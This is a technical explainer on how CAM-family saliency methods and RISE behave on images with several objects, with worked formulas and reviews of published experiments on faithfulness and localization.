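# HiResCAM, RISE and the CAM family of saliency methods on images with several objects

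## What these heatmaps are and why several objects make them harder

A saliency method takes a trained vision model and one image, and produces a heatmap, an array of values for how much each location in the image mattered to one of the model's outputs. Developers overlay the heatmap on the image in colour to check why the model gave its answer. This is fairly easy with one object in the frame, but with several, the heat for one object often spills onto its neighbours, misses an object it should cover, or breaks up into specks. The overlay alone can't show whether the method is at fault or the heatmap is accurately showing a fault in the model.

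A photograph shows a large dog close to the camera, a cat next to it, and a small dog further back. In a heatmap for "cat", cat is the target class and both dogs are distractors, which are objects of any other class. If the heatmap is for "dog" instead, the cat is the distractor and the target class has two instances (individual objects).

### What the model computes

The last layer of an image classifier produces one number, called a class score or logit, for each class the model can recognize. A model trained on the standard ImageNet photographs produces 1,000 scores. A score can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale, so a further step usually turns the scores into probabilities.

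Softmax is usually used when each image has one right answer. It exponentiates every score and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities add up to one. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) defines it as a distribution over mutually exclusive classes. If an image contains both a dog and a cat, the two classes therefore have to share the total probability. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), a vision model gave a dessert photograph 0.47 for ice cream and 0.44 for chocolate sauce. The 0.44 probably doesn't mean the evidence for the sauce was weak, since ice cream was also a strong class in the image.

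A sigmoid converts each score separately into a value between 0 and 1, so dog and cat can both come out near 1. This suits models that have to label everything in a photograph. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows a picture of two birds that a model rated 100% bird and 39% person, which a single softmax could not produce.

The difference between score and probability matters when part of the image is covered. Suppose a model with only two classes scores our photograph 5 for dog and 4 for cat, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If covering both dogs lowers the dog score to 1 and leaves the cat score at 4, the cat's probability rises to 0.95. A heatmap for the score and a heatmap for the probability can therefore differ on whether the dogs matter to "cat". Cai (2025) notes in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that Grad-CAM, the best-known CAM method, typically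 explains the score. RISE, as Petsiuk and colleagues published it, uses the probability.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) computes its scores by passing the image through a series of layers. Each layer slides small filters over its input, and the responses of one filter form a feature map, or channel, which is a two-dimensional array with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. These maps get smaller in deeper layers. In ResNet-50, a common CNN, an image of 224 by 224 pixels ends up as 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a patch 32 pixels wide, though its value depends on a much larger area around that patch. One of these maps might respond to fur, and it would then have high values over all three animals in our photograph. Much of the difficulty with several objects comes from feature maps like this one, which respond to more than one object.

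A gradient measures how much an output would change if one of the numbers feeding into it changed slightly. The simplest heatmap, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, shows the size of the class score's gradient at every pixel, and it tends to be noisy. The gradient can also be calculated for each cell of the feature maps, where a positive value means that slightly more activation in that cell would raise the score for "cat". Because the gradient describes only small changes, it may not show how the score would change if the cat were removed from the picture.

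### Two ways to make a heatmap

Class activation mapping (CAM) methods use the model's internal feature maps. They multiply each map by a weight for how much it counts toward the target class, add the results and enlarge the sum to the size of the image. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on such methods since the first appeared in 2016, and found that most differ in how they obtain the weights, which layer they take the maps from and how they evaluate the result. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map into one weight. Draelos and Carin (2020) proposed HiResCAM as a correction in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. It keeps the gradient at each location separate. Both methods need only one forward pass and one backward pass through the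 network, but their heatmaps have low resolution, because a 7 by 7 grid stretched over a photograph gives soft blobs.

RISE multiplies the image by a random mask, an array of values from 0 to 1 that dims some regions and leaves others visible, and records the model's probability for the target class. It repeats this with thousands of masks. A location is hot in the heatmap if the probability tended to be high when that location was visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. RISE needs no access to the model's gradients or layers, so it applies to any model that returns a number for an image, but it has to run the model once per mask.

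Both approaches depend on assumptions. The gradient describes only how the model's output responds to small changes in the current image, and a dimmed image may be unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that, for every method of this kind, what counts as "important" depends on choices inside the method, so different choices can produce different heatmaps for the same prediction.

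### Distractors, instances and sizes

Our photograph contains three separate difficulties, and a method can cope with one of them and fail on another.

When the target is "cat", the method has to keep heat off the dogs. Cai used a similar picture, with a dog and a cat, and asked several CAM methods for three heatmaps: "tiger cat", "boxer" and "yellow lady's slipper", a flower that the model rated the least likely of all its classes. A good method should put no heat on either animal when the flower is the target, whereas a method that merely finds prominent objects would do well on the two animals but fail on the flower. According to *CASE* (2025), many activation-based methods produce nearly identical maps for different classes. The model can also cause the overlap. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) shows a map from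 CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in which the heat for "cat" also falls on a dog, and takes this as a sign that CLIP hardly encodes the two objects separately. Separation is possible in at least some cases. For the dessert photograph, *What Pixels Are Enough?* reports visibly different regions for ice cream and chocolate sauce.

The output layer's training also affects the spill. In *Class Re-Activation Maps for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) attribute the spill to the sigmoid. The training penalty used with it treats each class separately, so it doesn't rise when activation for "horse" lies on a cow. They trained pairs of models on COCO photographs, one with sigmoid and one with softmax. With 80 classes, the two models classified equally well, but the softmax model's heatmaps overlapped better with the objects. The gain was especially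 large for models trained on only five hoofed animals.

In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) attribute the problem to softmax instead. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so 105 and 104 give the same probabilities as 5 and 4. Raising the weight of one feature map by the same amount for every class therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged but brightens the heatmap wherever that feature map is active. If the feature map responds to fur, for example, the heatmap for "cat" also brightens over dogs. Oh and Noh added a second output layer with sigmoids and drew the heatmaps from it. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the share of correct object boxes rose from 60.8% to 62.7% for plain CAM but fell from 55.3% to 53.6% for Grad-CAM.

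These two diagnoses are compatible, since one concerns confusion between classes and the other an arbitrary zero point in the weights. The evidence from Chen and colleagues seems more relevant to an image of a cat among dogs. Their direct comparison used images with one label each, but the softmax stage they added as a remedy also improved the object masks on COCO and PASCAL VOC, where photographs often contain several classes.

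When the target is "dog" and the image contains two dogs, telling dogs from cats doesn't help separate them, because a CAM method applies the same class weights to both. The class score also doesn't measure how many dogs there are. A model can reach a high score from the large dog alone, and then a heatmap that leaves out the small one may be accurate. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a model also predicted "cow" for a photograph of a flock of sheep. Their maps showed that it recognized only the white sheep as sheep and took the black one for a cow, perhaps because its training photographs included few black sheep. Heatmaps can also merge separate instances. *TriLite* (2026), which describes a system for locating objects, reports that its maps merge several apples into one region. These maps don't distinguish classes, so objects of other classes don't explain the merging.

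Differences in object size cause a separate problem, even when the objects belong to the same class. In a photograph of two dogs, the small dog may fill only one or two cells of a 7 by 7 grid, and after enlargement its heat covers a good deal of background. The large dog spreads over many cells, of which perhaps only those at the head carry strong evidence. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports that CAM methods produce incomplete heat on large objects and too much heat on the background around small ones. RISE has a similar problem with the size of its mask cells. Petsiuk and colleagues concede that their maps are sometimes noisy, "especially in presence of objects with varying sizes".

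### Right about the model, wrong about the object

Checking whether a heatmap covers the cat in a picture measures localization, which is how well the heatmap matches the target object's location. Faithfulness is how well the heatmap matches what the model used. If a model gets the right answer from a part of the picture outside the object, a faithful heatmap will highlight that part and localize poorly.

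The standard example is a winning entry of the PASCAL VOC competition. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recount how researchers found that it recognized trains by the rails, boats by the water and horses by a copyright watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), which examined the boats and horses, found similar watermarks in about 20% of the horse images. For such a model, a heatmap that highlights the rails and not the train is faithful but localizes the train badly, while one that highlights only the train would be misleading.

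That model was of an older type, without a deep network, but CNNs have the same weakness. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, point out that labels naming only what is in each photograph can't separate trains from tracks if the two nearly always appear together. They grouped the internal features behind the CAM maps of a 1,000-class network and had a person mark the groups that belonged to something other than the object. There was at least one such group in 182 classes. (They too call these "distractors", but include background such as tracks and snow.) Suppressing the marked groups raised localization for speedboats from 42% to 80%, but lowered it for a few classes. A box around a whole person often counts as correct for a bath towel, so heat on the wrong object had been improving the score.

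The reverse error, a well-placed heatmap that misrepresents the model, is easier to miss. Draelos and Carin show a photograph in which Grad-CAM highlights only the plant for the label "potted plant", while HiResCAM shows that the model also used other parts of the image. Anyone scoring by location would prefer the Grad-CAM map. Cai complains that work on several CAM variants confuses localization with explanation this way, and Petsiuk and colleagues object that scoring against a box drawn around a car penalizes a heatmap for correctly including the road. Poor localization still counts against a heatmap if there is independent reason to think that the model relies on the objects themselves, but the photograph rarely provides that reason.

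### Speckle, misplaced heat and missing instances

Random speckle, meaning small hot spots scattered over grass or sky, is the fault most safely blamed on the method. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute the background noise in RISE's failed examples partly to the limited number of masks. Pixel-level gradients look grainy because they vary erratically in deep networks. A simple check for RISE is to run it again with new random masks, since speckle from the sampling will move and heat that reflects the model should stay roughly where it was.

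Heat on the wrong object is more ambiguous. In the picture of two birds, the map for "person" highlighted mainly the left bird, and it was apparently correct, because the model took parts of that bird for a person. A method that spreads heat over every prominent object could also produce this pattern. To test our photograph, we could cover the dogs and see whether the cat's score changes. A clear drop suggests that the model was using the dogs. The test should use the score rather than the softmax probability, which can rise for the reason given earlier. Even the score needs some caution, because a dog-shaped grey patch is unusual in a photograph and could itself affect the result.

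When a "dog" heatmap covers the large dog in an image but misses a small one, the display is worth checking first. CAM methods usually rescale the map so that its highest value is 1, and a small dog with a fifth of the large dog's heat can then look blank. If the heat really is absent, covering only the small dog won't show whether the model recognizes it. When either dog is enough for a high score, covering one changes the score little, so this test would make both look unimportant. It is more informative to cover the large dog, note the "dog" score, and then cover the small one too. If the score drops only at the second step, the model could recognize the small dog and the heatmap left it out.

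## How Grad-CAM and HiResCAM assign heat to each object

CAM and Grad-CAM give each feature map a single weight, whereas HiResCAM weights every position separately. So if a cat and a dog trigger the same feature map equally strongly, CAM and Grad-CAM assign both animals the same heat from that map. HiResCAM can assign them different heat, depending on the layers that follow the feature maps, but in a standard ResNet it also assigns them the same heat.

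The formulas below are for one target class with score s. Aₖ(i) is the activation of feature map k at position i, and Z is the number of positions (49 for a 7 by 7 grid).

### CAM and the class score

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for pooling networks. These are CNNs that average each feature map over all positions and then apply one fully connected layer, which multiplies each average by a learned weight wₖ and adds the products and a constant b, called the bias:

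s = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢ Aₖ(i)

The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so the same score is also

s = b + (1/Z) Σᵢ [ Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i) ]

The expression in square brackets has one value per position, and it is the CAM heatmap:

CAM(i) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i)

Averaging the heat over all positions and adding the bias gives the class score. Each cell's heat is therefore its share of the score, a property most saliency methods lack.

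The following example uses invented numbers for the photograph of the large dog, the cat and the small dog, with "dog" as the target class. The network has three feature maps, and each animal fills one cell.

| Animal | Fur map (weight 1) | Dog-snout map (weight 2) | Cat-face map (weight −1) | Heat for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dog | 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Small dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

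The cat activates the fur map as strongly as the large dog does, and its heat is negative only because its face counts against "dog". If cat faces had a weight of 0, the cat's heat would be 2, higher than the small dog's. The cat's heat also depends on the arbitrary zero point that Oh and Noh described. Raising the fur weight from 1 to 2 for every class moves the cat's heat from −1 to 1.

In general, two positions with the same activations in every feature map get the same heat for every class, so CAM can only separate objects that the feature maps already separate. The feature maps often do separate them. For example, in one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the heat for "dome" lay on the round upper part and the heat for "palace" on the flat lower part.

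### Averaging the gradient or keeping it in place

CAM doesn't work for a network such as VGG16, which passes its feature maps through several fully connected layers. Zhou and colleagues had to strip those layers out and retrain, and classification usually got 1 to 2 percentage points worse. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by taking the channel weights from gradients. Write gₖ(i) for the gradient of the class score with respect to Aₖ(i). Grad-CAM averages it over all positions and uses the result to weight the whole feature map:

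αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ gₖ(i)

Grad-CAM(i) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i) )

The ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because negative cells probably belong to other classes in the image. When they left it out, localization error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%, and they concluded that negative values mark confusion between classes that occur together.

Draelos and Carin left out the averaging instead. HiResCAM multiplies the gradient and the activation position by position and then sums over the feature maps:

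HiResCAM(i) = Σₖ gₖ(i) · Aₖ(i)

A ReLU and a rescaling usually follow here too.

The difference shows up in an example with one feature map and four positions. A dog is at the first position and a cat at the second, the activation is 2 on each animal and 0 elsewhere, and the target is "dog". The gradient is +3 at the dog, −1 at the cat and 0 at the two empty positions. HiResCAM gives the dog 3 × 2 = 6 and the cat −1 × 2 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. Grad-CAM first averages the gradients, (3 − 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and then multiplies the whole map by this weight, so both animals get 0.5 × 2 = 1. (LayerCAM, a variant that according to Cai applies a ReLU to the gradients before multiplying, would give 6 and 0.)

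The cat and the dog look equally important in the Grad-CAM map, although more activation at the cat would lower the dog score. Draelos and Carin note that a single weight can keep or invert the whole pattern of a feature map, but can't rescale or invert only part of it. If the gradient at the cat were −3, the average gradient would be zero and the feature map would contribute no heat to either animal.

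Grad-CAM's gradient averaging can mix up objects, but it doesn't always, because a real network has hundreds of feature maps and their errors can partly cancel. Selvaraju and colleagues show a picture of a cat and a boxer dog where Grad-CAM puts heat only on the cat for "tiger cat" and only on the dog for "boxer".

In the worst case, an object gets heat even though the model can't use it. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the image, and most CAM methods still gave positive values there. Grad-CAM's formula suggests a reason. Cells that the model doesn't use have a gradient of zero, but Grad-CAM multiplies their activations by a feature-map weight that comes from the cells the model does use. HiResCAM would multiply those activations by their local gradients and get zero, provided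 that the model doesn't use those cells in the layer that the heatmap comes from. Some tests on composite images deliberately create this situation by disconnecting part of a grid of pictures from the class score.

Draelos and Carin also give two examples from chest CT scans. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM placed the heat in the lungs, while Grad-CAM placed it on the body wall and the heart. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

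### What the HiResCAM proof covers

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for CNNs in which the last convolutional layer feeds into one fully connected layer. Without pooling, such a layer has a separate weight wₖ(i) for every feature map and every position, and the class score is

s = b + Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ(i) · Aₖ(i)

If one activation Aₖ(i) changes slightly and everything else stays fixed, the score changes by wₖ(i) times that amount. The gradient gₖ(i) is therefore just the weight wₖ(i), and putting this into the HiResCAM formula gives

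HiResCAM(i) = Σₖ wₖ(i) · Aₖ(i)

This is the inner sum of the class score. Before the ReLU, the heat over all positions adds up to the score minus the bias, and a position has positive heat only if it raised the score. The bias is the same for every image, so leaving it out loses nothing specific to the photograph. In the example with four positions, the HiResCAM values add up to 4, the two animals' total contribution. The Grad-CAM values add up to 2 and have the wrong sign at the cat.

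The proof is correct, but it applies to cells of the last feature maps, not to pixels, so it's easy to read too much into it when several objects are close together. Each cell depends on a large area of the image, so part of the activation in a cell over the small dog can come from the cat beside it. Draelos and Carin consider it acceptable to enlarge the map to the size of the image because typical CNNs preserve spatial relationships. That seems fine when the image has one object, but with two animals side by side, the enlarged map may put heat on one animal that comes from the other.

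The weights wₖ(i) also don't depend on the image, because training fixes them. In a network of this kind, the gradients of +3 and −1 therefore stay with the two positions, whichever animal is there. If the dog and the cat swapped places and the feature map still responded equally to both, HiResCAM would give the cat 6 and the dog −2. That would still describe the model accurately, because it does count fur on the left differently from fur on the right. But the contrast between the two animals in this map would not show that the model can tell them apart. Any such ability has to come from other feature maps that respond to one animal and not the other.

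For the gradient to depend on which object is present, there have to be further nonlinear layers after the feature maps, and then the proof no longer applies. Take a network for which either of two dogs is enough. The activations at the dogs are a₁ and a₂, both equal to 1, and the score is

s = 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂)

Two fully connected layers with a ReLU between them can compute a score that is 1 when either or both dogs are present and 0 when neither is. When both are present, a small change in activation a₁ or a₂ doesn't affect the score, so both gradients are zero. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM then produce a blank map, although the score depends entirely on the dogs.

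Draelos and Carin note that HiResCAM can be computed for a network with several fully connected layers, or at an earlier layer of any network, but that it has no guarantee in either case. They knew of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for arbitrary networks and layers.

People also use HiResCAM outside this range. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a paper on aerial wildlife monitoring, applies HiResCAM and LayerCAM to the object detector Faster R-CNN and prefers them to Grad-CAM because they don't average over positions. The saliency maps come from the last block of the detector's backbone, the CNN that supplies its feature maps. Many layers follow that block, so the choice of method can make a difference. But the proof doesn't support this choice, which would need other evidence.

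### Why nothing changes in a pooling network

A pooling network also ends in one fully connected layer, so HiResCAM is exact there too. It does not improve on Grad-CAM in these networks, however, because pooling makes the gradient the same at every position.

This follows from the first formula for the score. Raising Aₖ(i) by a small amount raises the average of feature map k by 1/Z of that amount, and the fully connected layer multiplies the change by wₖ. It makes no difference which position i is. Hence

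gₖ(i) = wₖ / Z for every i

HiResCAM multiplies each activation by this number and gets

HiResCAM(i) = (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i) = CAM(i) / Z

Grad-CAM averages Z copies of the same number, so αₖ = wₖ/Z and the map is again CAM(i)/Z. After the ReLU, rescaling to a maximum of 1 removes the constant factor, so the CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps are identical. Selvaraju and colleagues proved this for Grad-CAM and CAM. Draelos and Carin extended the proof to HiResCAM and list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks of this type.

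If a Grad-CAM map for "cat" from the last layer of a ResNet-50 has heat on the dogs, the HiResCAM map will have exactly the same heat. In such a network, the Grad-CAM map has the same guarantee as HiResCAM, so warnings that Grad-CAM is unfaithful don't apply.

The result holds for the activations that the pooling layer averages. In a ResNet, these come after the final ReLU of the last block. If the feature maps come from a convolution inside that block instead, the gradients vary by position because the ReLU sets some of them to zero, and the methods then differ a little.

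The argument also holds with more than one fully connected layer. As long as the layers after the pooling receive only the averages, every position in a feature map has the same gradient. In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) turned malware files into images and classified them with such a network, which consisted of MobileNetV2, a small CNN, followed by pooling and two fully connected layers. On a scale from 0 to 1, their Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps differed by at most 0.0000003. They attribute the agreement to the small 7 by 7 grid and expect a larger difference at intermediate layers.

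They are probably right about intermediate layers, but pooling, not the grid, explains why Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree here. With pooling, the two methods should match exactly on a grid of any size, and a difference this small is about what rounding produces in 32-bit arithmetic. The methods differed visibly in Draelos and Carin's own test networks, which had no pooling and a slightly smaller final grid than the unmodified networks would have had.

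| What follows the feature maps | Example | Do Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ? | Which has the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, one fully connected layer | ResNet-50 | No | Both |
| Pooling, several fully connected layers | Bhavikatti and Stamp's MobileNetV2 | No | Neither |
| One fully connected layer, no pooling | Draelos and Carin's modified ResNet-34 | Yes | HiResCAM |
| Several fully connected layers, no pooling | VGG16 | Yes | Neither |
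| Further convolutional layers | Earlier layers of any of these | Usually | Neither |

### The experiments on PASCAL VOC 2012

To compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin had to build networks in which the two methods give different results. They took the convolutional layers of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet, and replaced the pooling with a new convolutional layer of 512 feature maps and one fully connected layer. They then trained both networks on 7,087 photographs from an enlarged PASCAL VOC 2012 set, using only labels for which of 20 classes each photograph contained. The test set had 1,449 photographs with 2,148 object masks, about 1.5 per photograph.

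The first experiment measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each heatmap and a reference map of the locations the model used. For HiResCAM, the distance was 0 for all 20 classes with both networks. For Grad-CAM, it ranged from 0.70 (potted plant) to 2.80 (airplane) with the DenseNet and from 0.63 (sofa) to 3.03 (airplane) with the ResNet.

The zeros are not independent evidence for HiResCAM, because the experiment compares HiResCAM with itself. The reference map is the sum of weight times activation at each position, which by the proof is the HiResCAM map. Barring a programming error, the result would also have been zero for a badly trained network or for images of pure noise. The Grad-CAM column measures the distance between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. It shows that averaging changes the map in trained networks, and changes it more for airplanes than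 for sofas. Whether this distance counts as an error depends on accepting the proof.

The second experiment measured the overlap between the heatmaps and the object masks using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the heated region and the object divided by the total area they cover. Turning a heatmap into a region requires a threshold, and Draelos and Carin chose the best one separately for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM had a higher overall IoU than HiResCAM on both networks, with 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet and 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet.

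The half-point difference is small, and the results vary a lot by class. With the DenseNet, HiResCAM had the higher IoU in 9 of the 20 classes, including birds (31.4% against 25.4%) and airplanes (35.5% against 30.6%). With the ResNet, it led in only 5 and tied in two. Grad-CAM had a large lead for sofas (36.3% against 28.3% with the ResNet), and it also led for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and TV monitors in both networks. Most of these objects stand among others in a room. The networks may have recognized furniture partly from the objects around it, in which case a faithful map would put heat on those objects and overlap less with the furniture. Draelos and Carin similarly take the low IoUs in general as a sign that the networks used background and correlated objects, and they reject IoU as a measure of whether an explanation is correct. They don't report results separately for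 photographs with one object and with several, so the experiment can't settle whether this explains Grad-CAM's lead on furniture.

The third experiment used 250 randomly chosen pairs of an image and a class. For each pair, five crowd workers saw the two ResNet heatmaps side by side, in random order and without the methods' names. They judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the labelled object, and could also answer that the two were alike. In all, 42 people made 3,750 judgements. More workers chose Grad-CAM than HiResCAM as bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, as smoother in all 20, and as more focused on the object in 18. For dogs, 71% of the answers rated Grad-CAM as bigger and 14% HiResCAM, while for potted plants the figures were 22% and 68%. Each class had only 12 or 13 pairs on average, so the figures for single classes are rough.

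The second and third experiments support Draelos and Carin's view that Grad-CAM tends to spread heat beyond what the model used. In one case they worked through step by step, Grad-CAM did this by giving too much weight to a few feature maps that happened to cover more of the object. The extra heat helps when the goal is to find the whole object. In a photograph with several objects, though, it could fill in the rest of the target or spread onto a neighbour, and neither experiment measured how much of it landed on distractors.

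### Does averaging merge or hide instances?

In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) argue that Grad-CAM can miss some instances of an object because of its averaging step. They cite earlier work on aerial images in which Grad-CAM located only one of five airplanes, and they offer a derivation to explain this result.

Two objects occupy separate regions of one feature map, each with N positions. The gradient is G₁ everywhere in the first region, G₂ everywhere in the second, and zero elsewhere. Grad-CAM's channel weight is then

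α = (N/Z) · (G₁ + G₂)

If G₁ is much larger than G₂, it dominates the sum. The same weight multiplies both regions, so the map doesn't reflect the difference between G₁ and G₂. The earlier dog and cat example shows this, with N = 1, Z = 4, G₁ = 3 and G₂ = −1.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't explain the missing airplanes. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, so two airplanes with the same activations get the same heat even if their gradients differ. An airplane with a weak gradient would even get more heat than it does from HiResCAM, because its gradient is averaged with the other airplane's stronger one. If their gradients cancel, both airplanes can disappear. For only one to disappear, their activations must differ, for example because they activate different feature maps.

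The derivation also assumes that gradients differ by position, but at the last convolutional layer of a pooling network the gradient is wₖ/Z everywhere, both on the airplanes and on the tarmac between them. So G₁ equals G₂, the gradient outside the objects isn't zero, and averaging the gradients loses no information. Klotz and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 in their tests. Unless they changed how these networks end, their derivation doesn't describe the maps they evaluated.

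Grad-CAM had the best average over ten metrics among the five explanation methods in those tests, and it came first in five of six localization comparisons. But I would not count this as evidence that it handles instances well.

The datasets label land cover, such as forest or urban land, and don't count objects. The margins over random heatmaps were sometimes tiny, such as 0.50 against 0.47 on one dataset, and the localization metrics scored lowest in Klotz and colleagues' reliability check. The derivation remains relevant for networks like VGG16 and for earlier layers, where gradients vary by position.

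### What else can hide an instance in a pooling network

At the last layer of a pooling network, the channel weights are the same for every dog in the image. If one dog is missing from the heatmap, the cause must be the activations at its location or later processing of the map.

The simplest reason an object gets little heat is that the feature maps respond weakly to it. In the table of invented numbers, the small dog triggers the fur map a little and the snout map not at all, so its heat is 1, compared with 8 for the large dog. The black sheep in Petsiuk and colleagues' photograph may have been a similar case. Selvaraju and colleagues report comparable gaps. In one picture, Grad-CAM highlighted the faces of two people but not their clothes, and in another it missed bicycles whose frames were too thin for a 14 by 14 grid.

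Training with average pooling should partly counteract this. Zhou and colleagues argue that low activations anywhere pull the average down, so a network does better if it responds to every informative part of an object. With max pooling, which keeps only the highest activation, one part is enough. They trained GoogLeNet both ways and got similar classification errors, but localization error was 56.4% with average pooling and 57.8% with max pooling. The same reasoning might extend to a second dog, but the experiment didn't test that, and ImageNet photographs mostly show one class.

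A neighbouring object can also cancel an object's heat. Suppose the cell over the small dog reaches far enough to pick up the cat's face, with an activation of 1 in the cat-face map. Its heat for "dog" falls from 1 to 0. A stronger cat-face response would make the heat negative, and the ReLU would remove it. The model then appears to have missed the small dog, although the fur map did respond. The map before the ReLU helps here, since a clearly negative value points to competing evidence, while a value near zero in every feature map points to no response.

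Thresholds remove more instances when heatmaps are used to draw boxes. Zhou and colleagues kept only cells with at least 20% of the maximum heat, and Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%. The small dog has 12.5%, so both thresholds would remove it. Both groups then drew one box around the largest connected region, so even a second dog with as much heat as the first would get no box if it stood apart. A single box in a picture of five airplanes therefore doesn't show that the heatmap missed the other four.

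When two instances are close together, their cells touch, and enlarging the map blends them into one blob. A finer grid helps with this and with small objects. Zhou and colleagues removed some of GoogLeNet's last layers to get a 14 by 14 grid instead of 7 by 7, and the localization error fell from 60.1% to 56.4% even though the network classified less accurately. An earlier layer of an unchanged network also has a finer grid, and there HiResCAM and Grad-CAM do give different maps. But neither has a guarantee at that depth, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's localization got steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers.

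## How the other CAM variants behave with several objects

Most CAM variants keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change only the weights. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) distinguishes variants with one weight per feature map from those with a separate weight for every position. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use one weight per feature map, so a cat and a dog that activate a map equally get the same heat from it. LayerCAM weights every position separately but ignores evidence against the target class, so it can leave heat on a distractor that HiResCAM would remove.

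### Grad-CAM++ and small instances

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) aims to fix Grad-CAM's tendency to highlight only some of several objects of the same class. The paper argues that two dogs seen from different angles may activate different feature maps. Since Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole map, a feature map with few active positions gets a low weight, and the dog that activated it appears faint in the heatmap.

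Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with three invented feature maps of 80 positions each. The activation and gradient are both 1 at 15 positions in the first map, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, and the gradient is 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM therefore gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, although each may have detected a dog equally well. They would like all three maps to count equally.

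Grad-CAM++ therefore gives each position its own factor qₖ(i) when it adds up the gradients, and it drops negative gradients. With Sₖ for the sum of all activations in feature map k, the weight βₖ of the map is

βₖ = Σᵢ qₖ(i) · ReLU(gₖ(i))

qₖ(i) = gₖ(i)² / (2 · gₖ(i)² + Sₖ · gₖ(i)³)

Wherever the gradient isn't zero, the factor simplifies to 1 / (2 + Sₖ · gₖ(i)). In the invented example, the three weights are 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The largest map's weight is now less than twice the smallest map's, compared with 7.5 times in Grad-CAM.

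This works only because the gradients in the example are large. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, measured Sₖ · gₖ(i) in the last convolutional layer of VGG16. For a sample image, most values lay between −0.2 and 0.15, so nearly all the factors were between 0.48 and 0.53. They found that the factors also clustered around one half across 10,000 photographs. A factor that is the same everywhere cancels when the map is rescaled, leaving Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero before averaging. If the gradients in the example were 0.01 instead of 1, the largest map would again count 7 times as much as the smallest.

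Lerma and Lucas also object to the derivation of the factor. The derivation starts from one equation per class with a huge number of unknown factors, so there are infinitely many solutions. It then differentiates the equation as if the factors were constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving ax = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that a = 2x. The formula is also unstable when Sₖ · gₖ(i) is close to −2, and they found individual factors as extreme as −1.4 million.

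A practical comparison multiplied 4,219 photographs by their heatmaps and recorded the probability of the correct class. On average, this probability was 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, and 1.16 times as high with Grad-CAM using only positive gradients. With gradients from the softmax probability instead of the class score, the figures were 1.27 and 1.25. Dropping negative gradients therefore explains most of the improvement. The comparison didn't treat photographs with several instances separately, but Grad-CAM++ seems unlikely to make a small dog much more visible in the heatmap, because the method's factors barely vary.

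Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported better localization for Grad-CAM++ on PASCAL VOC 2012, where they compared VGG16 heatmaps with the boxes around all instances of a class. When they counted every pixel with any heat, the overlap was 0.34 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.33 for Grad-CAM. When they counted only pixels above a quarter of the maximum, it was 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.28 for Grad-CAM. This suggests that the Grad-CAM map often covered the rest of the objects, but more faintly.

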